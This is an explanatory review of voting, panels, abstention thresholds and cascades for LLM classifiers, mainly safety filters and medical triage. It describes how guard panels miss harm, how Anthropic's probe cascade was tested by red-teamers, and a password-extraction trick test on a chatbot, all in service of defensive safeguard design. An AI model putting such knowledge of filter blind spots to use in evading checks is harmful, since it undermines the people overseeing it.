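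Their measurements on 15 open models show the same weak effect. They read verdicts from the models' internal activity by two methods. With the first method, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

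A developer can instead select models by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Panels of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers on separate test questions than other panels of similar accuracy.

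The number of correct answers rose only slightly. These panels gave no answer unless three members agreed, so some of the former errors probably became unanswered questions. A filter with two labels would not get that part of the benefit, because five votes would always produce a majority.

A panel of different models can still be more accurate than repeated votes from one model. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples, which made the three models equivalent to 1.6 independent votes and the three samples equivalent to 1.2. The mixed panel was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate. On a set of maths problems where the models' errors were more alike, its advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

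### A panel of small safety judges

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested panels on a safety task. Five open models answered 5,000 prompts, of which 30% were benign, 30% malicious and the rest complex or borderline. Six judge models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters then labelled each answer harmful or safe with a single digit, at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers compared the majority verdict of each of the 20 possible three-judge panels with three votes from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six judges, and with a single verdict from the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B.

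In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful answers caught, and the second is the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged. The figures for mixed panels are medians over the 20 panels.

| Model that wrote the answers | Mixed panel | Three votes from Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 43.6% / 3.5% | 49.6% / 5.4% | 31.6% / 6.8% |
| GLM-4 32B | 41.4% / 4.7% | 51.4% / 6.4% | 26.7% / 6.4% |
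| phi-4 | 21.6% / 2.9% | 30.6% / 3.2% | 23.2% / 7.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.5% / 10.8% | 37.9% / 4.8% | 36.0% / 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.2% / 12.9% | 36.6% / 4.8% | 13.2% / 0.6% |

The typical mixed panel raised fewer false alarms than three votes from Llama on the first three models' answers, but caught less harm. On the two Qwen models' answers, it caught more harm and raised more false alarms. A different threshold on a single judge's score could produce a similar trade-off, so the table is weak evidence that diversity improved the judgements.

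The F1 score combines the share of harmful answers caught (recall) with the share of flags that are correct (precision), and is high only when both are high. Mixed panels had a higher median F1 than three votes from Llama on answers from two of the five models, in one case by only 0.2 points. Of the six judges, the study tested only Llama with three votes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of diversity from differences between Llama and the other judges.

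In one example, a panel did correct a repeated error. Llama voted "safe" all three times on a model-written story in which girls humiliate a sexist boy. In a mixed panel, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 outvoted Llama and flagged the story, in line with the reference label.

The reference labels all came from one large model, Qwen3-235B, which used the same prompt as the small judges. The study therefore can't show whether a panel of weak judges beats a single strong one, because the strong judge's labels are correct by definition. Qwen3 8B was in half the panels and belongs to the same family as the reference model, which may have made those panels look better than they are.

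To check the labels, the researchers had another model label 100 of the answers. The two models agreed on 99, but only nine of the 100 were labelled harmful by at least one model, so the check provides little evidence about harmful answers, which matter most. The researchers call the check "Human validation" in one figure, although no person labelled the answers. The reported kappa of 0.795 does not match the printed counts, which give 0.94.

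Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to sort answers by risk, but not as a complete safeguard. The panel saves mainly memory. It saves less computation than its size suggests because the reference model uses only about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, roughly as many as three small judges combined.

### Larger gains on ordinary categories

In *Majority Rules*, Kamen and Kamen (2025) report much larger gains from combining models. Ten models sorted 8,660 texts into the 698 categories of an advertising taxonomy, and each text could belong to several. The best single model had an F1 of 0.55, while panels of two, five and ten models reached 0.73, 0.82 and 0.92.

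*Majority Rules* scores each category by how many models chose it, how specific it is and how closely it relates to the other suggestions, rather than taking a simple majority. It keeps categories that score at least 0.65. Kamen and Kamen chose that threshold on the same texts they used to measure the result, and F1 was only 0.78 at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.74 at 0.80. Some figures are also inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.75, the reported accuracy is 100% even though the panel missed 28% of the correct categories and the paper's own definition counts those misses as errors.

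Part of the gain is still plausible, because the single models assigned too many categories. Claude 3.5 found 79% of the correct categories, but more than half of its labels were wrong. With hundreds of categories, different models often add different wrong labels, and a threshold removes those that few models share. In a filter with two labels, all models that are wrong about a text give it the same label, so panels may help more with naming the type of harm than with deciding whether a text is harmful.

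### Weighted votes and weak members

A simple majority gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose a method called Optimal Weight, which gives each model a weight based on its accuracy, x. With two labels, the weight is

w = ln(x / (1−x))

The program adds up the weights of the votes for each label and picks the label with the larger total. If both labels are equally likely beforehand and the models' errors are independent, a vote from a model with accuracy x multiplies the odds of its label by x/(1−x). Each weight is the logarithm of that factor, so adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds, and the program picks the more probable label.

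A model with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 70% accuracy has a weight of 0.85. In a panel of one 90% model and two 70% models, the weaker two have a combined weight of only 1.69, so the strong model always decides the weighted vote. A simple majority would let the weaker two outvote it and would lower the accuracy from 90% to 87%. The weaker models help only if each is right more than 75% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, a simple majority of the three reaches 93% accuracy.

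Ai and colleagues tested the method on preferences between answers (UltraFeedback), exam questions (MMLU) and predictions of which women would drop out of a maternal health programme (ARMMAN). They estimated each model's accuracy without correct labels, from how often it matched a combined answer.

| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |
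| Four stronger models, simple majority | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Four stronger models, weighted | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| All eight models, simple majority | 70.2% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| All eight models, weighted | 72.4% | 88.6% | 84.9% |

Adding four weaker models lowered the accuracy of a simple majority vote on all three tasks. Weighting the models recovered all of the loss on UltraFeedback and part of it on the other two, but on every task the eight weighted models still did worse than the four stronger ones weighted on their own. Chen tested all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a simple majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

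A model can also harm a panel by repeating other members' errors. When Kohli removed Gemini 2.5 Pro from the nine judges, the panel's accuracy on MNLI rose by 1.3 points, even though Gemini was more accurate than four of the other judges. Gemini's errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, so the three often voted for the same wrong label. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy doesn't correct for this, and in Kohli's tests it gained at most 0.2 points over a simple majority on any of the four tasks.

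Estimating accuracy from agreement can make the problem worse. If most of a panel shares an error, a model that gets those items right disagrees with the others and receives too little weight. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

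Optimal Weight also treats the two labels as interchangeable, which does not suit a safety filter. A judge might catch half of all harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. Its "unsafe" vote would then multiply the odds of harm by 0.50/0.05, or 10, while a "safe" vote would multiply them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.5. The "unsafe" vote is much stronger evidence and should have more weight. An operator with labelled data can measure both rates for each judge and weight the two votes separately, but must still allow for correlated errors.

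### Different prompts for one model

An operator with only one suitable model can vary the prompt instead, which can cancel errors that depend on the wording or layout. In Hu's guard tests, swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" could reverse the balance between false alarms and misses. Suppose the content of a message gives "flag" a lead of 0.4 in the model's scores, and a preference for the letter A adds 1.0 to whichever option is labelled A. The lead is 1.4 when A means "flag" and −0.6 when A means "do not flag". The two verdicts conflict, but averaging the leads cancels the letter preference and gives 0.4.

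Averaging across prompts cannot remove an error that the model makes under every wording. The prompts must also express the same policy. If one asks whether a message is harmful and another asks whether it breaks the law, averaging the votes combines answers to different questions.

There are few measured examples of panels that vary the model or prompt. The closest is Niimi's restaurant-review experiment, in which each of five runs had a different sample review in its prompt. With randomly chosen samples and a temperature of 0.8, the median of the five ratings was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than an average single run. In Niimi's other study, five runs with an identical prompt gained 2.9 points. The two studies used slightly different models, but there is no sign in their results that varying the prompt improved on repeated voting with the same prompt at that temperature.

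Rewording the prompt does not make different models more independent of one another either. When Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine judges, the mean correlation on MNLI was 0.394, compared with 0.391 for the original wording. Reversing the order of the labels gave 0.399.

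## Voting thresholds, abstention and human review

Repeated runs and panels both produce a count, such as two "unsafe" votes out of three. The operator has to decide how many such votes are needed to flag an item. A majority is the usual choice, but the best number depends on how common harmful items are and on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The operator can also leave a split vote undecided and pass the item to a person or a stronger model.

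### How many votes should raise a flag

Suppose three classifiers each catch 90% of harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and they vote on 100,000 items, 100 of them harmful. If their errors are independent, all three miss a harmful item with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Flagging every item that at least one classifier flags therefore catches 99.9 of the 100 on average. All three pass a harmless item with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, so the same rule raises about 14,250 false alarms.

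In the last two columns of the table, the classifiers are not independent. All three always agree on a random half of the items and vote independently on the rest. This gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5, slightly above the 0.33 to 0.44 that Kohli measured between judges.

| Votes needed for a flag | Caught (independent) | False alarms (independent) | Caught (correlation 0.5) | False alarms (correlation 0.5) |
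|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9 | 14,250 | 95.0 | 9,620 |
| Two of three | 97.2 | 720 | 93.6 | 2,860 |
| Three of three | 72.9 | 12 | 81.5 | 2,500 |

One classifier alone would catch 90 harmful items and raise about 5,000 false alarms. If the classifiers' errors are independent, a majority vote catches more harmful items and raises fewer false alarms. Flagging an item on any single vote instead of a majority catches 2.7 more harmful items but raises about 13,500 more false alarms, so it makes sense only if a missed case is at least 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring a majority instead of unanimity adds only about 29 false alarms for each extra harmful item caught.

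Correlated errors shrink the differences between the voting rules. They weaken unanimity most, because a harmless item that all three classifiers misread is flagged under every rule. An operator who multiplied the three error rates would expect 12 false alarms under unanimity but get 2,500. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all three rules would produce the same results as a single classifier.

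The classifiers should also vote without seeing one another's answers. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) tested panels of six models. The average member flagged 36.4% of harmless items when answering alone, 56.5% when asked again with silent peers, and 87.5% after reading a peer's message with the wrong label. With silent peers, the majority raised fewer false alarms than the average member. After the wrong message, the majority flagged every harmless item, because at least four of the six members almost always vote to flag when members are wrong that often.

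### Thresholds in practice

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how the voting threshold affected a panel of 14 judges. The judges assessed feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had marked about 7.5% of the feedback as invalid. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

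Even the better rule let through more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, because nearly all the judges were too lenient. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of it, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A developer also needs human labels to find out that four is the right number.

About 9.7% of the judgements in this experiment had no usable label, so the voting rule also has to define how to count a missing vote. Jain and colleagues found that missing votes badly distorted the majority vote's estimates of how good each model's feedback was, but hardly affected the four-vote rule, which counts a missing vote as no objection. In a safety filter, the same convention would count every crashed judge as a vote for "safe".

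In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) varied the number of judges instead. Their panels accepted a model-written database query only if every judge called it correct. Some judges working alone accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones, which a person would then have to check. Performance differed considerably among panels of the same size, and those that included the two strongest models were often among the best.

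The same trade-off appears when models select studies for a medical review. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports that requiring two "include" decisions gave higher precision, while requiring only one gave higher sensitivity. When one was enough, 66 pairs, made up of two models or a model and a person, found every relevant study in a set of 800 abstracts. The researchers tried many combinations on that set, so some of the 66 would probably miss a few studies in a new set.

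### Disagreement as a warning

If five runs of one model split three to two, the item is borderline for that model. An operator can use such splits to decide which items need further review.

Lowering the temperature hides this warning. If a classifier answers with one token and an item has a vote share of 0.6 at T = 1, five runs disagree 91% of the time at T = 1, 84% at T = 0.5, 46% at T = 0.2 and never at T = 0. At T = 0, an operator who sees only the labels cannot tell a borderline item from a clear one, even though the model's scores for the borderline item are still close. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), which estimates uncertainty from differences between sampled answers, warns that such methods should not be expected to work at very low temperatures.

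When a reasoning model moderates content, the label's probability in any one run tends to be close to 0 or 1. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) averaged the probability over many runs, which moved some of these extreme scores towards the middle. The average worked better than a single run at T = 0, though each additional run helped less than the one before. The best temperature was between 0.7 and 1.0.

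The best temperature for detecting uncertainty varies between models and tasks, and finding it requires labelled data. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) avoid this search by using a different temperature for each run. They drew five answers to every question, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, and calculated uncertainty from how much the answers differed. They measured how well this uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

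Across four models and four question sets, the mixed temperatures scored on average 3.77% below the best fixed temperature for each case, which the researchers identified from the test results. A single temperature chosen because it worked well in other cases scored 5.34% below that best temperature, and a randomly chosen one scored 5.85% below it.

The benefit depended on how they calculated uncertainty. In one of their five methods, they showed the model its sampled answers and asked whether a given answer was true. With that method, a fixed temperature chosen at random did better than the mixture in 10 of 12 cases. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, and answered open questions rather than classifying items. For a guard model whose probabilities the operator can read, mixing temperatures is unnecessary.

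### Letting the vote abstain

With abstention, the program gives a verdict only if enough votes agree, and otherwise defers the item. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues measure the result by yield, the share of items that get a verdict, and trust, the share of those verdicts that are correct. The table shows both for five independent votes between two labels.

| Votes that must agree | Yield and trust at a vote share of 0.7 | Yield and trust at a vote share of 0.4 |
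|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 100%, 84% | 100%, 32% |
| Four of five | 56%, 94% | 42%, 21% |
| Five of five | 17%, 99% | 9%, 12% |

A stricter threshold makes verdicts more trustworthy on items that the model usually gets right and less trustworthy on items that it usually gets wrong. Average trustworthiness can still rise, because the program defers most items of both kinds on which the votes tend to be nearly even. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold cannot increase the total number of correct verdicts. Abstention therefore helps only if someone else can handle the deferred items.

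In their test on 500 clinical reports, stricter thresholds raised trust from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity, from 85% to 94% for the narrowing of a valve, and from 70% to 93% for leakage through it. On multiplication problems, 50 votes from Llama 3 70B raised trust from 61% to 88%. They plot the yield without giving figures and call the drop in yield relatively modest. Temperature rarely changed which answer won their votes, but it can change the yield because it affects how often the winner reaches the threshold.

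Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) report the share of answers deferred in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each student's answer to a science question ten times. The program accepted the most common grade if its share of the votes reached a threshold, and otherwise deferred the answer. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Grades and threshold | Deferred | Accuracy of accepted grades | Wrong but accepted, as a share of all answers |
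|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades, 55% | 1.8% | 77.4% | 22.2% |
| Two grades, 95% | 14.4% | 81.1% | 16.2% |
| Five grades, 55% | 7.2% | 59.3% | 37.8% |
| Five grades, 95% | 46.0% | 64.1% | 19.4% |

With two grades, disagreement picked out doubtful answers well. The model's most common grade was right on only 52% of the additional answers deferred at the stricter threshold, about as good as a coin toss. But most of the errors remained. With ten runs, a threshold of 95% requires all ten to agree, so the model gave the same wrong grade ten times to about 16% of all answers. (Some of these may be disputes about the reference grade.)

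No voting threshold can defer an item on which every vote is wrong. To find such items, an operator has to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, which takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If five in every 100,000 messages with unanimous "safe" votes are harmful, a reviewer would have to read 20,000 of them on average to find one.

Unanimity among different models is somewhat stronger evidence, as long as their errors differ. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* accepted a label only when all the models agreed. On six datasets, this rule did better than a majority vote on all the key measures but saved less human work.

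### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some methods use a labelled sample to choose a threshold that guarantees, with high probability, that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a set limit. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) extends this guarantee to a whole series of judges, in which the cheapest judge decides if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the item to a stronger one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step for judging factual answers: a judge with low confidence looks up evidence before the program abstains. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to choosing the best of several answers.

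A limit on overall error is nearly useless for a safety filter, because harmful items are rare. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that labels everything "safe" has an error rate of 0.1% and meets a limit of 1%. The operator needs a separate limit on the share of harmful items missed, and testing it requires harmful examples. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 5% of harmful items, a developer needs to test it on at least 59 harmful examples with no misses. The result applies only to traffic that resembles those examples.

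### What reviewers have to read

An operator might block items with three flags, pass those with none, and send the rest to human reviewers. In the example of three independent classifiers, reviewers would receive about 14,260 items, of which only 27 are harmful. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 475 hours.

Most of this work is on items with a single flag.

| Flags | Items to review | Harmful items among them | Hours of review | Hours per harmful item |
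|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 736 | 24.3 | 25 | 1 |
| One of three | 13,527 | 2.7 | 451 | 167 |

An operator with few reviewers would therefore send them only the items with two flags. If the reviewers treated every disagreement alike, they would spend nearly all their time on harmless items. The operator must also decide whether to block an item while it waits for review. A delay of several hours may be acceptable for a forum post, but not for a chatbot's reply or a patient who needs urgent care.

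Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared the verdicts of trained reviewers and language models with labels settled by experts on two content policies. The majority verdict of three reviewers had an F1 score 3.4 points higher than a single reviewer's on one policy and 2.7 points higher on the other. The majority verdict of three language models came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of the single reviewer's score. On such policies, sending a disputed item to one reviewer may therefore add little accuracy, though the reviewer may make different mistakes from the models.

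### Checking and regenerating

When the item is a model's own answer, the program can discard a doubtful one and generate another. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) calls this repeated checking with regeneration. One model writes an answer, and n identical checkers, sampling at a temperature above zero, each approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again.

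The failure rate depends on how often bad and good answers pass. If a share b of new answers is bad, and bad and good answers pass with probabilities P_b and P_g, then

failure rate = b × P_b / (b × P_b + (1−b) × P_g)

If checking an answer once costs c times as much as writing it, the average cost, in multiples of writing one answer, is

cost = (1 + nc) / (b × P_b + (1−b) × P_g)

The denominator is the share of answers that pass, so strict checkers raise the cost by forcing more attempts.

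Watts and Sokol tested six checkers on two tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time without checkers, while 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong with them, at 6.6 times the cost. In the other task, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. The checkers reduced the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. By the formula, the cost was about 11 times as high, because each check cost more than writing the answer.

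The paper gives the approval threshold as four of six, but its figures fit a threshold of three. For the maths task, the formula predicts a failure rate of 15.4% if three approvals are required and 3.7% if four are, and the password task shows the same mismatch. Requiring four approvals might therefore have produced considerably lower failure rates than those published.

The method can fail if the checkers are more likely to approve some bad answer than any good one. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as cost rises if the answer most likely to be approved is a safe one. They estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 109 times the basic cost on the first task and 160 times on the second. Those estimates come from samples of at most 100 answers, which are too few to support them. A type of bad answer that appears 1% of the time can easily be absent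 from a sample of 100, and if the checkers favour it, adding more checkers will increase its share of the approved answers.

Repeated attempts also cause delay. The maths task needed an average of 2.4 attempts for each accepted answer, and a user would have to wait for all of them. Running the checkers one after another saves money because the program can stop once the outcome is certain, but it makes each attempt slower than running them all at once.

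### A cheap screen before a strong classifier

Most traffic is harmless and easy to classify, so running several strong models on every item wastes computation. In a cascade, a lightweight classifier checks everything and passes only some items to one that needs more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose lightweight first stage rejected most of the negative cases.

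*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. It adds almost no computation because the model already produces that activity while writing its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

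Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system gives verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million queries, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would be refused.

The table compares it with earlier designs. The last column counts the serious weaknesses testers found when they tried to get past each system.

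| System | Computing cost | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading every exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system used about 40 times less compute than running one classifier on everything, but not all of that saving came from using two stages. In the first cascade, a newer model and better software reduced compute threefold, and the cascade itself reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it ran on all the traffic and so made up 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute removed most of what remained.

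The evidence on safety is less precise, because the last three systems had only one to five serious weaknesses each, too few to rank them reliably. Still, the comparison suggests that the cheap system was not much worse than the expensive ones.

A cascade resembles a unanimity rule, because an item that the first stage clears never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful items and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because a false alarm there leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal. Anthropic's probe escalated about 110 exchanges for every one the system flagged.

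The two stages also help more if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with a smaller classifier's. Averaging the Haiku classifier's scores with the probe's also stopped more attacks than averaging them with the smaller classifier's, even though the probe takes far less compute to run.

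## Temperature and voting in medical classification

Medicine is a good field for testing lower temperatures and voting, because clinicians can label the cases and the consequences of each mistake are fairly clear. Recent studies cover deciding how urgently a patient needs care, judging suicide risk, and extracting labels from clinical reports. Lowering the temperature often made verdicts steadier but rarely made them more accurate. The studies of both methods used invented cases or existing records, so they don't show how either would affect patients in everyday care.

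### Emergency triage

*Toward Clinical Generative AI* summarises a 2024 study in which Franc and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the urgency of 61 written cases on a Canadian triage scale. They ran each of six prompts 30 times on every case, for a total of 10,980 triages. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 21% of the variation in the ratings, and changing the prompt accounted for 4%. ChatGPT rated urgency correctly in 47.5% of triages, overestimated it in 38.7%, and underestimated it in 13.7%.

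In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested how temperature affects GPT-4o mini. Harada combined six urgent scenarios with invented patients to make 24 cases in Japanese. For each case, the model chose one of ten actions, from waiting at home to calling an ambulance. Harada ran each of two prompts 15 times per case at T = 1 and ten times at T = 0.

| | T = 1 | T = 0 |
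|---|---|---|
| Runs that gave the case's most common action, narrative prompt | 44% | 91% |
| Runs that gave the case's most common action, structured prompt | 46% | 93% |
| Actions that were not urgent enough, narrative prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Actions that were not urgent enough, structured prompt | 99.7% | 100% |

At T = 1 the model switched between actions, but nearly all of them were too mild. At T = 0 it usually settled on one action, which was self-care for a sudden severe headache, a swollen face with throat discomfort, and bleeding that would not stop. Voting could not have helped either, because at most about one answer in 360 was urgent enough.

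The prompts probably made the failure look worse than it would be in a real triage tool. The model was told to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, and to avoid treatment advice, so some answers may describe what an untrained person would do rather than what that person should do. Harada based the acceptable actions on published Japanese guidance and research, and no clinicians reviewed the cases.

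*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* tested five chatbots three times each on 3,831 anonymised eye referrals. ChatGPT 4o put only 72% of the referrals in the same category all three times. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% in the first run to 68.1% in the second, a difference of 160 referrals. This is too large to come from independent random draws on each referral, so something else probably changed between the runs, such as the model version or the earlier text in the conversation. If a whole run can shift like this, votes taken close together may share the same shift, and voting may then help less than the majority formula predicts.

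Clinicians also disagree about urgency. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites American data in which staff assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of emergency visits, overestimating urgency in 28.9% and underestimating it in 3.3%. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence*, nurses chose the same level as the physician for 53.1% of children, while ChatGPT 4o did so for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. These figures don't show whether the models varied more or less than clinicians, because that comparison needs repeated runs on the same patients.

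Models can also share a tendency to rate patients as more urgent than physicians do. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* compared seven models' ratings with those in the records of 39,375 patients, and all seven rated urgency higher on average than the physicians had. A panel of these models would probably do the same, so it might miss few emergencies but raise many false alarms.

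### Suicide risk: one model, many runs

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) measured variation between runs and disagreement between clinicians on the same real cases. The study used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people. Four trained counsellors answered 16 questions about risk factors for each transcript, and the answers together gave one of four risk levels. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, answered the same questions 30 times at each of three temperatures.

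The table shows agreement on whether a case belonged to each level, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The model's prompt included worked examples.

| Risk level | Between clinicians | Between runs, T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| High | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Very high | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

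At T = 1, the model's repeated classifications varied about as much as those of different clinicians, and both were least consistent on the two middle levels. At T = 0, the model was much more consistent than the clinicians.

That consistency did not help the model find the patients at greatest risk. Thomas and colleagues took the majority answer from the 30 responses to each question, added up the results, and compared the resulting risk level with the clinicians' majority. For each risk level, sensitivity is the share of cases at that level that the model identified, and specificity is the share of other cases that it did not assign to that level.

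| Risk level | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: sensitivity / specificity | 48% / 70% | 57% / 74% | 62% / 71% |
| Very high: sensitivity / specificity | 31% / 92% | 28% / 92% | 28% / 93% |

The rise in sensitivity for high-risk cases amounts to about three patients, which could easily be chance. For very high risk, the vote missed about 70% of cases at every temperature. Some of these misses were less serious than they sound, because a very-high-risk case that the model rated "high" also counts as missed. A prompt without examples did much worse. Its runs agreed perfectly on which cases were at very high risk at all three temperatures, yet it caught only 6% of them. (The paper also reports an adjusted agreement of 0.75 with the clinicians for that prompt and risk level, which is hard to reconcile with so many missed cases.)

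The way the system selected text may explain part of the failure. For each question, the model received at most five excerpts of about 500 tokens, while the clinicians evaluated complete transcripts. Users at very high risk had sent a median of 370 messages. If the excerpts left out a message about a suicide plan, 30 votes on those excerpts could not recover it. Mixtral is a small, old model by current standards, so its error rates are weak evidence about newer models.

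Thomas and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity only for the 30-run vote, so their results cannot show whether voting caught more cases than a single run.

*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, a study of depression screening, suggests that the choice of system can matter far more than a small change in temperature. It gave 400 students' questionnaires to a GPT system and a Gemini system five times each. The GPT system's verdict varied between runs for 15.5% of students at T = 0 and 16.5% at T = 0.1, compared with 1.0% and 0.8% for the Gemini system. Yet the two were almost equally accurate, with macro-averaged F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.74. Similarly, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* found that verdicts at T = 0 and T = 0.1 matched in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons on written cases. Some of the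 remaining differences may be ordinary nondeterminism.

### Suicide risk: panels

Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) describe the best-documented panel in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*. Five OpenAI models and five clinicians rated the same 125 synthetic journal entries as no, low, moderate or high risk. Holley and colleagues counted moderate and high ratings as a decision to intervene. The clinicians' consensus was that 50 entries called for intervention.

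| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92–96% | 47% |
| Four newer models | 92–96% | 87–92% |
| Panel of all five | 94% | 91% |

The panel raised far fewer false alarms than its weakest member. It did not clearly catch more of the entries that needed intervention, because every model already caught at least 92% of them and each entry accounted for two percentage points. Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo would have avoided most of the false alarms without a vote.

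The clinicians chose the same one of the four levels only 56% of the time. The panel disagreed with the consensus on ten entries, and the published percentages imply that seven of those were among the 42 the clinicians felt least confident about. The clinicians hardly agreed with each other on these 42 entries (kappa 0.12), so some of the panel's apparent errors may be reasonable readings. GPT-4o mini, one of the panel's members, wrote all the entries, and the researchers kept only those that two clinicians thought could pass as human-written.

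Real posts were harder for a panel of models to classify. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist sorted them into four levels of severity. Three models from different companies rated the posts using the same prompt at T = 0. A three-way tie went to the most severe level.

| | Correct level | F1 for the two higher levels |
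|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49.0% | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 0.776 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.1% | 0.836 |
| Majority of the three | 55.6% | 0.802 |

The panel did better than its two weaker members but worse than Claude, which the other two sometimes outvoted when it was right. The F1 scores do not show whether the panel missed more severe posts than Claude or raised more false alarms. As in Kohli's test, the comparison slightly favours the best single model. One psychiatrist wrote both the labels and the prompt, but two others rated 20 of the posts and never differed from the first by more than one level.

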